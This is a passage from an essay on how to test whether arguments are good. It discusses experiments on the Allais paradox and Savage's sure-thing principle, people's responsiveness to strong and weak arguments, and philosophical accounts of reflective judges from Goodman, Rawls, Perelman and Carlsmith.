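Some of these people may have changed their choices by chance, since people often choose differently when they face the same lotteries again. But if chance were the only cause, those who had obeyed the principle should have switched to the two violating patterns in roughly equal numbers. They split 31 to 2, so Allais's argument clearly changed people's choices.

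Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of its readers as Allais's did. Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais's was more persuasive because 31 people switched from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way, but this comparison overlooks how many people read each argument. Allais's argument had 87 readers, and 36% of them switched. The switching figures imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's pattern and read Savage's argument, so the 16 who switched were 38% to 48% of them.

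The other 16 people persuaded by Savage's argument had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody defends. Between 18 and 27 people had started with that pattern, so most of them gave it up. This could mean that people hold on to a choice more firmly when there is some good reason for it. It could also mean that many of them had chosen carelessly and would have given in to any argument.

Participants might also have switched to please the experimenters, which psychologists call a demand effect. They were told they were under no obligation to do as "some economists" suggested. Humphrey and Kruse add that if people had just complied, both arguments would have had the same success rate, whereas Savage's persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's 36%. But much of that gap comes from the people with the reverse pattern. Without them, the rates are 38–48% and 36%, close to the equal rates that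 compliance would produce.

A separate experiment by Kruse provides better evidence. Some participants read only the argument against their own choices, while others read both arguments. The second group had no single recommendation to follow, yet Kruse found no difference in how often the two groups switched.

Even without demand effects, people may be pliable. Of the 147 participants, 63 (43%) did what their argument recommended. If a random 43% of the readers had done so without assessing the argument, and everyone else had kept their choices, Allais's pattern would have risen to between 56 and 61 people, and the reverse pattern would have fallen to between 10 and 15. The actual figures were 50 and 11. Humphrey and Kruse's most striking finding was that Allais's pattern became far more common than its reverse only after people had read the arguments. Purely pliable readers would have produced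 the same finding, because one argument supported Allais's pattern and neither supported its reverse.

### Showing people that they contradict themselves

An argument from an experimenter carries some authority, which can pressure people to accept it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce that pressure by asking people which rules they wanted to follow and then showing them where their choices broke those rules.

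The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw several rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries that had led people to violate the rules in earlier research. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, the screen showed the choices and the rule together. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

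One of the rules was independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Suppose someone would take the safe option if Savage's lottery had only tickets 1–11. Under independence, she must still take it when tickets 12–100 are added, as long as the added tickets pay the same under both options. Of the participants, 83% wanted to follow this rule, and 75% of those broke it at least once, producing 96 conflicts. In 34% of the conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule, in 16% they dropped the rule, and in 47% they left the conflict unresolved.

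Under Savage's argument, people should resolve the conflict by changing their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck only showed people a screen saying that the rule would have led to a different choice, and let them decide what to give up. They say people were in effect advising themselves, which they expected to be less embarrassing than being told by an expert that they had made a mistake.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also confront people with their own inconsistent choices, but break each inconsistency into steps small enough to be self-evident. Participants never see the rule itself stated. According to Herweg and colleagues, they revised their choices, on average, to agree with independence.

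An experimenter can establish that someone's choices conflict with a rule without first deciding whether the rule is right, which is an advantage over presenting an argument. But finding a conflict doesn't establish whether the choices or the rule is mistaken. If the rule is bad, a person who changes her choices to fit it becomes consistent but chooses worse.

### How people treat an absurd rule

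Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would accept anything an experimenter offered. Under reversed independence, someone who would take the safe option with tickets 1–11 must take the risky one once the other tickets are added. In the laboratory, only 14% wanted this rule. Just one participant in 110 wanted all six real rules and all six reversed ones, according to their appendix.

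The reversed rules are the nearest thing in this research to a weak argument. If people are responsive, they should be more willing to change their choices to fit a sensible rule than an absurd one. Nielsen and Rehbeck compared the two in the laboratory, and again in an online experiment with 500 people:

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Choices changed to fit | Rule dropped | Conflict left standing |
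|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

With the real rule as the strong argument and the reversed rule as the weak one, the responsiveness score D is 0.10 in the laboratory and zero online. The laboratory score is based on only 29 conflicts with the reversed rule, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

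The people in the two rows differ, which makes the online figure less damning than it looks. Only participants who had wanted a rule could come into conflict with it. Those who wanted the reversed rule tended to do worse on comprehension questions about the experiment, so some of them may have changed their choices because they had misread the rule. That row also leaves out the participants who showed some discernment by rejecting the absurd rule at the start.

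The laboratory results look better when all six rules are pooled. People changed their choices in 47% of conflicts with real rules and in 20% of conflicts with reversed ones. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data so that people with many conflicts didn't count for more than people with few. The overall difference remained, but when they tested the rules one at a time, only two showed a reliable difference. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other was the rule that someone who chooses A from a set of three should also choose it when one of the other two is removed.

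Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules on 451 new participants online. People who had wanted the rule but made choices that broke it changed an average of 21% of those choices to fit it, compared with 7% for the reversed version. So people seem to respond to the merits of a simple rule. But 51% of participants had initially said they wanted the reversed version, so an online participant's endorsement of any rule is weak evidence that they accept it.

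How the rules are presented also matters. Herweg and colleagues suspected that rules had looked attractive in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study partly because absurd ones appeared beside them, so they left the absurd rules out of their own study in Bonn. Both studies included branch independence, which fits Savage's table exactly. Under this rule, if both options pay the same on tickets 12–100, changing that shared prize must not change the choice. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 82% of participants wanted this rule, but only 40% of 237 participants did in the Bonn study.

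We can't attribute all of that difference to the absurd rules, because Herweg and colleagues also called the rules "choice assistants", explained them differently, and displayed the lotteries so that participants could see what each option would have paid on the same draw. That display makes it easier to anticipate the regret that Allais's defenders appeal to.

They also counted a violation as a mistake if the person later endorsed the rule and corrected her choices, and as intentional if she rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Across the four rules they studied, about 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. But the intentional group would also include participants who never understood a rule and so never endorsed it or changed their choices to fit it.

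### Two readings of a refusal

In 2010, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed letting people settle such questions for themselves. On his view, if someone understands that her choices break a rule and still stands by them, those choices are rational for her. Savage would have said she was persisting in an error.

The two views give opposite descriptions of the same people in the Osnabrück experiment:

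| What people did | Number | If Savage is right | If Allais is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle, then obeyed it | 32 | They responded to a good argument | Those who gave up Allais's pattern abandoned a reasonable choice |
| Kept breaking it | 28 | They were stubborn | Those with Allais's pattern were right to stand firm |
| Obeyed it, then broke it | 33 | They fell for a bad argument | Nearly all responded to a good argument |
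| Kept obeying it | 54 | They were right to stand firm | They may have missed a good reason, or had no need of it |

The sign of a D calculated from these figures depends on which argument is labeled strong. D is 32/60 − 31/87, or 0.18, if Savage's argument is labeled strong and Allais's weak, and −0.18 if the labels are swapped. Neither value is a fair measure of responsiveness, because the arguments have opposite conclusions and were given to different people.

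Larger experiments would not resolve this. Suppose people in general are either discerning or stubborn, and that an argument is either good or bad. The table gives the share who would refuse to change their choices in each case:

| | People are discerning | People are stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **The argument is good** | 20% | 80% |
| **The argument is bad** | 80% | 80% |

A very large experiment finds that 80% of people reject an argument. This rules out the combination of a good argument and discerning people. The other three combinations fit the result equally well: a good argument and undiscerning people, a bad argument and discerning people, or a bad argument and undiscerning people. How likely we should think each one is therefore depends on how likely we thought it was before the experiment.

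Imagine a follower of Savage who was 95% sure that the argument was good and had no opinion about people. Before the experiment, the three remaining combinations had these probabilities for her:

- good argument, stubborn people: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475
- bad argument, discerning people: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- bad argument, stubborn people: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

After the experiment, she should be 90% sure (0.475 / 0.525) that the argument is good and people are stubborn. By the same arithmetic, a follower of Allais who was 95% sure that people are discerning, and had no opinion about the argument, should be 90% sure that the argument is bad and people are discerning. Both have reasoned correctly from the same data, and testing another million people would not bring their views closer.

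Bayle and colleagues write that violations of independence are best understood as a rejection of the rule. They also suggest that independence may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken it, even with the rule in front of them. Either would explain why so few people in their study corrected their choices.

It would help to give half of the people who broke the principle Savage's argument, and the other half a weak argument for the same conclusion: "The biggest prize is the same in both choices, so if you take the safe option in one, you should take it in the other." The weak argument is plainly worse because it leaves out the chances of winning and every other prize. An experimenter can be sure of that without deciding whether Savage's second premise is true.

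If 53% changed their choices after Savage's argument and 50% after the bad one, most of the people who switched in Osnabrück probably did so because they were pliable. If only 15% changed after the bad one, people were responding to something in Savage's reasoning, or at least to how reasonable it looked. Neither result would show whether the people who resisted Savage's argument were stubborn.

### Letting the people who understand best decide

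Slovic and Tversky suggested a way to tell whether the fault lies with the people or the argument. They wrote that the more deeply someone understands a principle, the more readily they will accept it, a claim known as the understanding/acceptance principle. If so, researchers can compare people who understand a principle well with people who understand it poorly, or explain the principle and see which way people move. Movement towards the principle would count in its favour.

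Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, tried both methods. They expected that if a standard is correct, people with greater cognitive ability and a stronger tendency to reflect will follow it more often. They defended this with the well-established finding from intelligence testing that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on almost all others. If abler people seem to do worse on a new task, researchers may have marked the wrong answer as correct.

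Many standard rules of reasoning pass the test of whether more able people follow them more often. In one experiment with about 530 students, those with higher SAT scores did better by the usual standards on all seven reasoning tasks, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.41. The tasks included logic problems with unbelievable conclusions and choices between statistical evidence and a friend's emotional testimony. However, students with high scores have probably also learned more of the textbook rules at school, so they might follow a textbook rule more often even if it were wrong.

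Slovic and Tversky's experiment gives the sure-thing principle no such support, because explaining both sides didn't move people towards it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's study offers a second test, since its online participants also answered ten questions designed to measure reflection and ability. When people with below-average scores found that their choices conflicted with independence, 36% changed the choices and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed the choices and 30% dropped the rule. If the more reflective people are the better judges, this counts somewhat against independence.

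We get a different answer from the same experiment if we look at understanding instead. People who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to want independence initially, and less likely to want its reverse. Once Nielsen and Rehbeck took this into account, reflection scores no longer predicted which rules people wanted. So the answer depends on whether "understanding" means grasping the rule or being good at puzzles, and on whether "acceptance" means wanting the rule or sticking to it when it conflicts with what one would otherwise choose.

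Response times are also ambiguous. People who changed their choices to fit independence made their first click after about 28 seconds, compared with about 41 seconds for people who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had a stronger preference for following the rule. But the slower group may have thought harder, in which case their decision to drop it should perhaps carry more weight.

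A question with a known answer is a better test of the understanding/acceptance principle itself. One problem Stanovich and West used went roughly like this. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test always detects it, but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive, and nothing else is known about them. How likely are they to have the disease?

In a group of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of being ill. Yet students who answered more than 90% had higher cognitive ability, on average, than those who answered less than 10%. Explaining the correct reasoning did not shift students strongly towards it.

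A similar result came from a problem about a taxi accident. In a city where 15% of taxis are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41. More able students tended to answer more than 70%, in effect trusting the witness and forgetting how rare blue taxis are.

By the understanding/acceptance principle, these results count against the standard answers, and Stanovich and West treat them as a reason to doubt that Bayes' rule applies to such problems. Some philosophers have also argued that it may not apply, because population figures can be a poor guide to an individual case. But in the disease problem the person is picked at random and nothing more is known about them, so the population figure is the right one to use. Anyone could confirm the 2% by testing enough people and counting.

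The students who answered less than 10% may not have reasoned well either. Some could have just repeated the 1 in 1,000 or the 5% from the question. The result therefore shows that abler people can favour a wrong answer and stay with it after an explanation, but not that abler students are worse at probability. If researchers had used those students to certify the argument for 2%, they would have graded a sound argument as weak.

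In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) sees little evidence that anyone can successfully use the principle to choose between rival standards. The paper's subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it", describes a coherent position. Allais presumably understood Savage's argument as well as anybody, and he still rejected it.

An experimenter can at least test whether people who reject Savage's argument have understood it. After someone reads the argument, the experimenter can show her two new pairs of lotteries and ask which choices would violate the principle. She can answer correctly without accepting the principle. If most of the people who reject the argument fail this test, their rejection is little evidence about the argument's quality. If they pass, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation, and the remaining question is whether they are right to reject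 the second premise.

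## Is it circular to define a good argument as one that reflective judges accept?

Suppose many people understand Savage's argument, think it over carefully and still reject it. Some philosophers would conclude that the argument is bad, because they define a good argument as one that people accept after careful reflection.

This would give an experimenter a way to grade any argument, including those with value premises that logic can't check. She would find some reflective judges, people who have thought carefully under good conditions, and ask them. But she has to say who these judges are. If she says that they are the people who can recognise a good argument, she is reasoning in a circle:

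1. A good argument is one that reflective judges accept.
2. A reflective judge is someone who accepts good arguments and rejects bad ones.
3. So anyone who rejects a good argument is not a reflective judge.
4. So reflective judges accept every good argument, and a stress test of them cannot fail.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people whose choices break the sure-thing principle, 60 would change their choices after Savage's argument but not after the poor argument that the biggest prize is the same in both choices. The other 40 would change theirs after the poor argument but not after Savage's. If the experimenter assumes that Savage's argument is the good one, the 60 are her reflective judges. All of them respond to the good argument and none to the bad one, so the responsiveness score D is a perfect 1. If she assumes instead that the poor argument is the good one, the 40 are her reflective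 judges, and D is again 1.

### Three claims about acceptance

People who appeal to reflective judges may be making any of three claims:

- **Definition.** Acceptance by reflective judges is what makes an argument good.
- **Evidence.** Acceptance by reflective judges makes it more likely that an argument is good.
- **Settlement.** When people can't agree how good an argument is, they should act on what reflective judges accept.

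A jury's verdict settles whether a defendant goes to prison. A conviction is also evidence that he committed the crime, but it doesn't make it true that he did. Someone can say "The jury convicted him, but he is innocent" without contradicting herself. If a good argument were by definition one that reflective judges accept, nobody could consistently say "Reflective judges accept this argument, but it is a bad one."

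Only the definition claim can make a stress test empty, and only if the people being tested are the judges whose acceptance defines quality. O'Keefe made this complaint about pretests. If the experimenter tests other people, D can take any value, but it measures how closely those people agree with the judges.

Under the evidence claim, the judges can be wrong. Suppose they accept 80% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones, and half of all arguments are good. An argument they accept then has a 73% chance of being good (0.8 / 1.1). But to measure those two acceptance rates, we need arguments whose quality we know without relying on the judges.

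The settlement claim is not about quality. A hospital ethics committee that must decide by Friday can follow its most thoughtful members without assuming they are right.

### Goodman's virtuous circle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a version of this definition for rules of reasoning. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, explain his view and then argue against it. Goodman was responding to David Hume's puzzle about what justifies inferences from the past to the future. For example, we expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it always has, but nothing guarantees that it will.

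Goodman answered that an inference is justified if it follows an accepted rule, and a rule is justified if it fits the inferences we accept. He admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous, because we can revise either the rules or the inferences to bring them into agreement.

For example, someone might believe that a remedy works if most people who take it recover. Then she notices that this rule implies that tea cures colds, which she doesn't believe, so she amends it to require a comparison with people who didn't take the remedy. The amended rule conflicts with her belief that herbal drops cured her last winter, so she gives up that belief. When her rules and inferences need no further adjustment, they are in what John Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. For Goodman, "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either".

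This is appealing because any deeper justification of our rules would itself be reasoning, and so would need rules of its own. Goodman also avoids the second step of the circle, because he doesn't select people by whether they accept good arguments, but he never says who "we" are.

### Reflecting and still getting it wrong

Stich and Nisbett object that people can be in equilibrium with terrible rules. For example, a roulette player keeps betting on the same number because he thinks it is overdue. He reasons this way regularly and would probably endorse the rule if someone stated it to him.

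Educated people have endorsed it too. Henry Coppée, a former professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in an 1874 edition of his *Elements of Logic* that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the closer its appearance comes to certainty.

Coppée may have confused two probabilities. The chance of at least one six in twenty throws is 97%. But if the first nineteen throws were not sixes, the chance of a six on the twentieth is still one in six.

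Stich and Nisbett also describe experiments in which people saw figures like these:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Share who recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

The treatment makes no difference to recovery, but many people concluded that it helps because many of those who received it recovered. Their rule agrees with their inferences, so Goodman would have to call both justified. A grader who relied on these people would certify a bad argument for a useless treatment.

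There is less evidence that people would stand by such rules on reflection. Stich and Nisbett admit that some of their cases rest on anecdote and on guesses about what a careful study would find. They also agree that someone can often talk a gambler out of his rule. One could ask him whether past throws of a die affect later ones and, when he says no, how a run of misses could then make a six more likely.

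But Stich and Nisbett found that persuasion can also work against the correct view. They told some people that a fair coin must produce about equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a run of heads. A few who held the correct view began to doubt it. Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons, but they think that with suitable guidance many people could come to accept either rule on reflection.

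That seems to me to go beyond the evidence, because those people had heard only one side. Anyone could have shown them that the argument for extra tails is flawed, because the proportion of heads gets closer to half without any. If ten heads come first and 500 of the next 1,000 flips are heads, the total is 510 heads in 1,010 flips, or 50.5%. To show that reflection has no single outcome, researchers would have to give people both arguments and the best replies to each, and find that they still disagree.

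Philosophers call this fuller kind of reflection wide reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels gave the best-known account of it. A person's rules and verdicts must fit with each other and with her other beliefs, including beliefs about how dice work and what leads people into error. She must also have considered rival principles and the arguments for them.

This works well for dice, because we can test the background beliefs by counting throws. We have no similar test for the premise that taste is not a good enough reason to make animals suffer. A vegetarian and a meat-eater could both know all the facts about farming, consider every major ethical theory, and still reach equilibrium on opposite sides.

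Circularity can also return when someone chooses which arguments people should reflect on. Nobody has time to consider every argument about meat, so the experimenter has to select some. If she includes only the good ones, she must already have the judgments of quality that people's reflection was supposed to provide.

### Can most people's standards be wrong?

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen answered no to the question in the title of his 1981 paper, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* As Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, explains it, Cohen's argument runs roughly like this:

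- The correct standards of reasoning are the simplest principles that fit most of people's intuitions about particular inferences.
- A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason also looks for the simplest principles that fit those intuitions.
- So the two sets of principles are the same, and the underlying ability can't be faulty.

Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes, but he compared these to slips of the tongue. A tired speaker can lose track of a sentence without forgetting her grammar. If Cohen was right, a stress test could show that people were distracted or forgetful, but never that they had bad standards.

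Some mistakes, however, don't look like slips. In one experiment, people saw four cards, each with one half covered. They had to say which cards they needed to uncover to test the rule that every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The correct choices are the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. Some people who had picked only the first card then uncovered both and saw that the second broke the rule, but many of them still insisted that they had needed to see only the first.

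Stich's main objection is that people may differ in their underlying principles of reasoning, as French and Korean speakers differ in their grammar. Nobody has to decide which grammar is correct, but if people's principles of reasoning differ, Cohen needs to say whose are correct. If each person's principles are correct for her, the gambler is reasoning well. The children of very tall parents are, on average, less exceptionally tall, but if the majority's principles are correct, it is probably a mistake to expect this. Stich concludes that in such cases most people reason badly.

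Cohen suggested that the ability to reason may be innate, which could make it the same in everyone. Stich replies that only evidence about how people reason can settle this. He thinks the experiments make large differences between people very plausible, but they don't rule out Cohen's explanation that people share the same principles and apply them badly.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

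When two standards conflict, researchers who study reasoning often assume that the one people follow, or the one the ablest people follow, is correct. In 2011, the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans objected that this infers an "ought" from an "is". The same objection can be made against the understanding/acceptance principle.

*From Is to Ought* (2016), a collection of papers on this debate, describes one camp as holding that human thinking is, in essence, what it ought to be. Some in this camp argue that if false beliefs get animals killed, natural selection should have left us with methods of reasoning that mostly lead to true beliefs.

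Stich answers with an experiment on rats. Researchers gave them food with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided the flavour afterwards, even when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. In the wild, this habit could be worth having even if food caused only a minority of rats' illnesses. Suppose food is to blame one time in ten, and a rat loses 1 unit by giving up a harmless food and 100 by eating a poisonous one again. On average, the rat then loses 0.9 units by avoiding the food and 10 by eating it. It does better by treating the food as poisonous, although it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

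What people accept can still be evidence of what they ought to accept, if we assume that they are usually right about the subject. This is the evidence claim, but on moral questions nobody has a track record to support that assumption.

Elqayam and Evans advised psychologists to describe how people think and stop measuring them against a standard. An experimenter who followed this advice could report that 60% of readers changed their judgment after one argument and 20% after another. She couldn't call the difference responsiveness, because that would imply the first argument was better.

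### Asking the experts

Stich and Nisbett first tried to repair Goodman's account by specifying whose equilibrium counts. The gambler could ask a statistician, whose judgment carries more authority than his own reflection. On this version, a rule is justified if it fits the reflective practice of the relevant experts, so the gambler's rule is unjustified.

They then rejected this version too. Someone might say, "I know the experts reject this principle, but I've thought about it carefully and they are wrong." She may be foolish to say so, but she isn't contradicting herself, as she would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts".

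Stich and Nisbett eventually concluded that when a speaker calls a rule justified, she means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people she considers appropriate. Two speakers may disagree about who those people are, and Stich and Nisbett think reasoning can't always resolve this. They compare such disagreements to political disputes, where the outcome depends on social power, personal style and historical accident.

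Stich and Nisbett's account has an odd result for the cosmological argument, which specialists in the philosophy of religion would probably rate higher than other philosophers would. One experimenter could call the argument strong based on the specialists' judgments, another could call it mediocre based on the other philosophers' judgments, and both could be right. The experimenters seem to disagree about the argument, but on this account they would disagree only about whose judgments to rely on.

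A simpler explanation of why the gambler should listen to statisticians is that their predictions hold up when someone counts the throws. If every statistician adopted the gambler's rule tomorrow, sixes would still come up one time in six after a run of misses. So expert acceptance is evidence that a rule is good, but it doesn't make the rule good. This is also why someone can say without contradiction that the experts are wrong.

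### An audience of all reasonable people

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca appeal to a much larger group. They hold that people argue to win an audience's agreement, and they distinguish persuading from convincing. A speaker persuades by winning over a particular audience, but to convince, she must offer reasons that every rational being should accept. They call this imagined group of all rational beings the universal audience.

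In *The Rhetorical Theory of Argument is Self-Defeating*, Aikin (2011) points out that even if people argue to win agreement, it doesn't follow that we should judge their arguments by how much agreement they win. Witnesses likewise testify to be believed, but being believed doesn't make their testimony good.

Perelman's universal audience is meant to avoid this problem, since a speaker can win a vote and still fail to convince that audience. For the same reason, nobody can poll it. A passage quoted in *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) describes its agreement as a matter "not of fact, but of right", meaning that everyone who understood the reasons would have to accept the conclusion.

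But the speaker has to imagine this audience, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca recognise that her picture of it depends on whom she considers normal. A vegetarian might imagine all reasonable people agreeing with Rachels, and a meat-eater might imagine them disagreeing. When a real person objects, either can reply that the objector isn't being reasonable. Critics therefore charge that the idea relies on the notion of reasonableness it was supposed to explain.

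*Perelman's Universal Audience* defends the idea by arguing that real people can correct the imagined audience. It discusses a 1999 open letter to Jack Straw, the British Home Secretary. The Law Lords had ruled that General Pinochet was immune from prosecution in Britain for crimes committed before 1988. The writer, who had been tortured in Chile before that year, accepted the cutoff date but described the suffering behind it, appealing to the conscience of anyone who read the letter.

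People criticise laws this way, and their reactions can reveal a consequence that lawmakers overlooked. But a reaction doesn't show that the argument that produced it is good. The case against the ruling would have been no weaker if most readers had been indifferent to it. A moving letter in favour of a cruel punishment might also convince many people that the punishment is right.

### Choosing judges by their traits

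Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, designed a method to avoid circularity. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that they match the judgments of competent people. If "competent" meant "accepts these principles", the match would not support them.

Rawls defines competent judges by their traits. They have at least normal intelligence, know the facts, and understand the conflicting human interests. They also look for reasons on both sides, stay open to changing their minds, and try to allow for their own biases. Rawls includes each trait because it helps people come to know things. He contrasts this approach with ideologies that credit one race or class with special insight, although belonging to it has no known connection with knowledge.

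He also restricts which of their judgments count. A judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict in similar cases. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by deliberately applying an ethical principle. Otherwise a utilitarian could derive her verdicts from utilitarianism and then cite them as support for it.

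Principles can also correct the judges. In Rawls's example, people often blame someone for a character trait that the person could not have chosen to change. When reminded of the principle against such blame, many decide that their judgment was wrong. Rawls calls the judges' verdicts the most likely place to find people's sense of right and wrong, but not an infallible one. This treats the verdicts as evidence, so the judges could fail a stress test.

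The traits required of judges can favour one side even if their description mentions no argument. Rawls requires judges to have sympathy with human interests. If an experimenter uses his list to choose judges for Rachels's argument, a vegetarian can object that it leaves out the hens' interests. If she adds sympathy with animals, a meat-eater can object that she has picked judges who will agree with Rachels. Perhaps this kind of choice helps explain why, as Alican (2017) says in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed.

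The list also contains a smaller circle. Rawls says reasonable people are willing to use the standards of inductive logic, and he thinks those standards get their support in a similar way, from the judgments of competent investigators. If we choose the investigators for their willingness to use inductive logic, we have assumed what we wanted to support. We can escape this circle by checking the standards against the outcomes of dice rolls and drug trials.

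Requiring agreement causes a different problem. If competent people are divided on a case, Rawls discards their judgments because he thinks it would be unreasonable to have any confidence in them. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends the reliance on consensus, arguing that everyone has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point. That may be true, but experimenters mostly run stress tests on questions where there isn't one. Rawls's method might leave no judgments at all about eating meat, for example.

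An experimenter could also be tempted to count a judgment as considered only if it survives counterarguments. Every considered judgment would then pass the stress test, because she would have excluded the ones that failed. As with grades, she has to decide which judgments count as considered before the test.

### Other people, other topics and repeated correction

She could also choose judges by how well they reason about other subjects, such as dice and medicine. This avoids the circularity because their selection doesn't depend on what they think of arguments about meat, but she again has to assume that skill with facts carries over to values. Having other people do the grading also avoids the circularity but, like pretests, doesn't remove shared errors.

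A more ambitious reply is to let standards and judges correct each other repeatedly, much as Dawid and Skene's method revises verdicts and error rates in turn. By itself, this can strengthen the opinion the experimenter began with. Suppose 60 of 100 judges accept the gambler's rule and 40 reject it. She takes the majority verdict as her standard and halves the weight of the 40. The rule's supporters then hold 60 of 80 units of weight, or 75%. After a second halving, they hold 60 of 70, or 86%. If the majority had initially rejected the rule, the same procedure would have led her to reject it.

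The result changes if she uses new information, such as a record of what happens after each run of ten throws without a six. In 6,000 such cases, the next throw would be a six about 1,000 times, the same rate as after any other run. She would then have to give more weight to the 40 who rejected the rule.

The history of temperature is an encouraging example. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Later they trusted thermometers over their own skin, with good reason. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in the same lukewarm bowl, will feel two different temperatures, while a good thermometer will give the same reading in that bowl whichever water it was in before.

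Moral judges can contradict themselves too. If a judge's verdict on a dilemma depends on which dilemma she read before it, an irrelevant detail influenced at least one of her answers. An experimenter can give such verdicts less weight without knowing the right answer. Repeated correction can therefore make moral judges more consistent, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make consistently.

### What if reflection makes values right?

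So far, we have assumed that an argument can be good even if reflective judges reject it. Some philosophers deny this for arguments about values. They think what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection, with full information and no confusion. Suppose Rachels's article would lead Maya, a meat-eater, to give up meat after such reflection. Does anything make his argument good for her apart from this effect?

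Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's reflection. For a realist, Rachels's argument is good if its premises are true and support its conclusion, and Maya's reflection has gone well if she accepts the argument for that reason. Even ideal reflection could in principle lead everyone to the wrong answer, so it would still make sense to stress-test ideal judges. But realists can't count how often reflection gets moral questions right, as they could count the results of throwing a die.

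Constructivists hold that the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure produces, just as the winner of a fair election is whoever gets the most votes. They define a good argument as one that ideal judges, rather than real ones, would accept. Ordinary stress tests can still be informative under this definition, because students who discuss an article for fifty minutes are not ideal judges, and an argument that moves them today might not move them after ideal reflection. Only a test of the ideal judges themselves would be certain to succeed. But constructivists have trouble grading arguments, since the grades depend on judges who don't exist.

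The constructivist can still work out some of those grades. Ideal reflection removes factual errors and contradictions, so an argument that relies on an invented statistic would lose its force. She can call an argument good because it corrects a false belief, exposes an inconsistency, or helps people properly imagine something they already knew. These reasons cover most of what Rachels says about farms, but not the premise about taste. To grade that premise, she would have to say what each reader would conclude after ideal reflection, which may depend on how that reflection works.

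The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to this view of values but doubts that anyone can specify the reflection it needs. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her might call this brainwashing before reading it, but she would call it insight afterwards. Full information presumably includes what is in the novel, so she can't determine which description is right by requiring full information.

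We could let her present preferences decide what counts as ideal reflection. But these may conflict, and she could choose badly, for instance by picking a procedure that fixes her beliefs before she has learned much. If we let her ideal self decide instead, the definition is circular again, because we need the procedure to find out what her ideal self would think. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Her approval of the procedure afterwards is not enough either, since effective brainwashing would make her approve of having been brainwashed.

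Carlsmith also considers a test that resembles the responsiveness score. If an orator could have convinced someone of anything, we should be suspicious of how he convinced her. An experimenter checks for this by replacing a strong argument with a weak one and seeing whether people still change their minds. But Carlsmith notes that most people would have grown just as attached to a different home town or family, and we don't usually think of those attachments as illegitimate. The novel, by contrast, affects readers because of its content, but may still be a kind of manipulation. So neither a high D nor a low one is enough to establish whether a change in values was legitimate.

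He accepts that different kinds of ideal reflection may agree on a lot. For example, he doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks. Where his idealised selves disagree, he would treat them as advisers and make the choice himself. He thinks such a choice partly creates his values, because there was no right answer for him to discover. If so, Rachels's argument could give Maya something to consider, but there might be no fact about what she would finally conclude that we could use to grade it.

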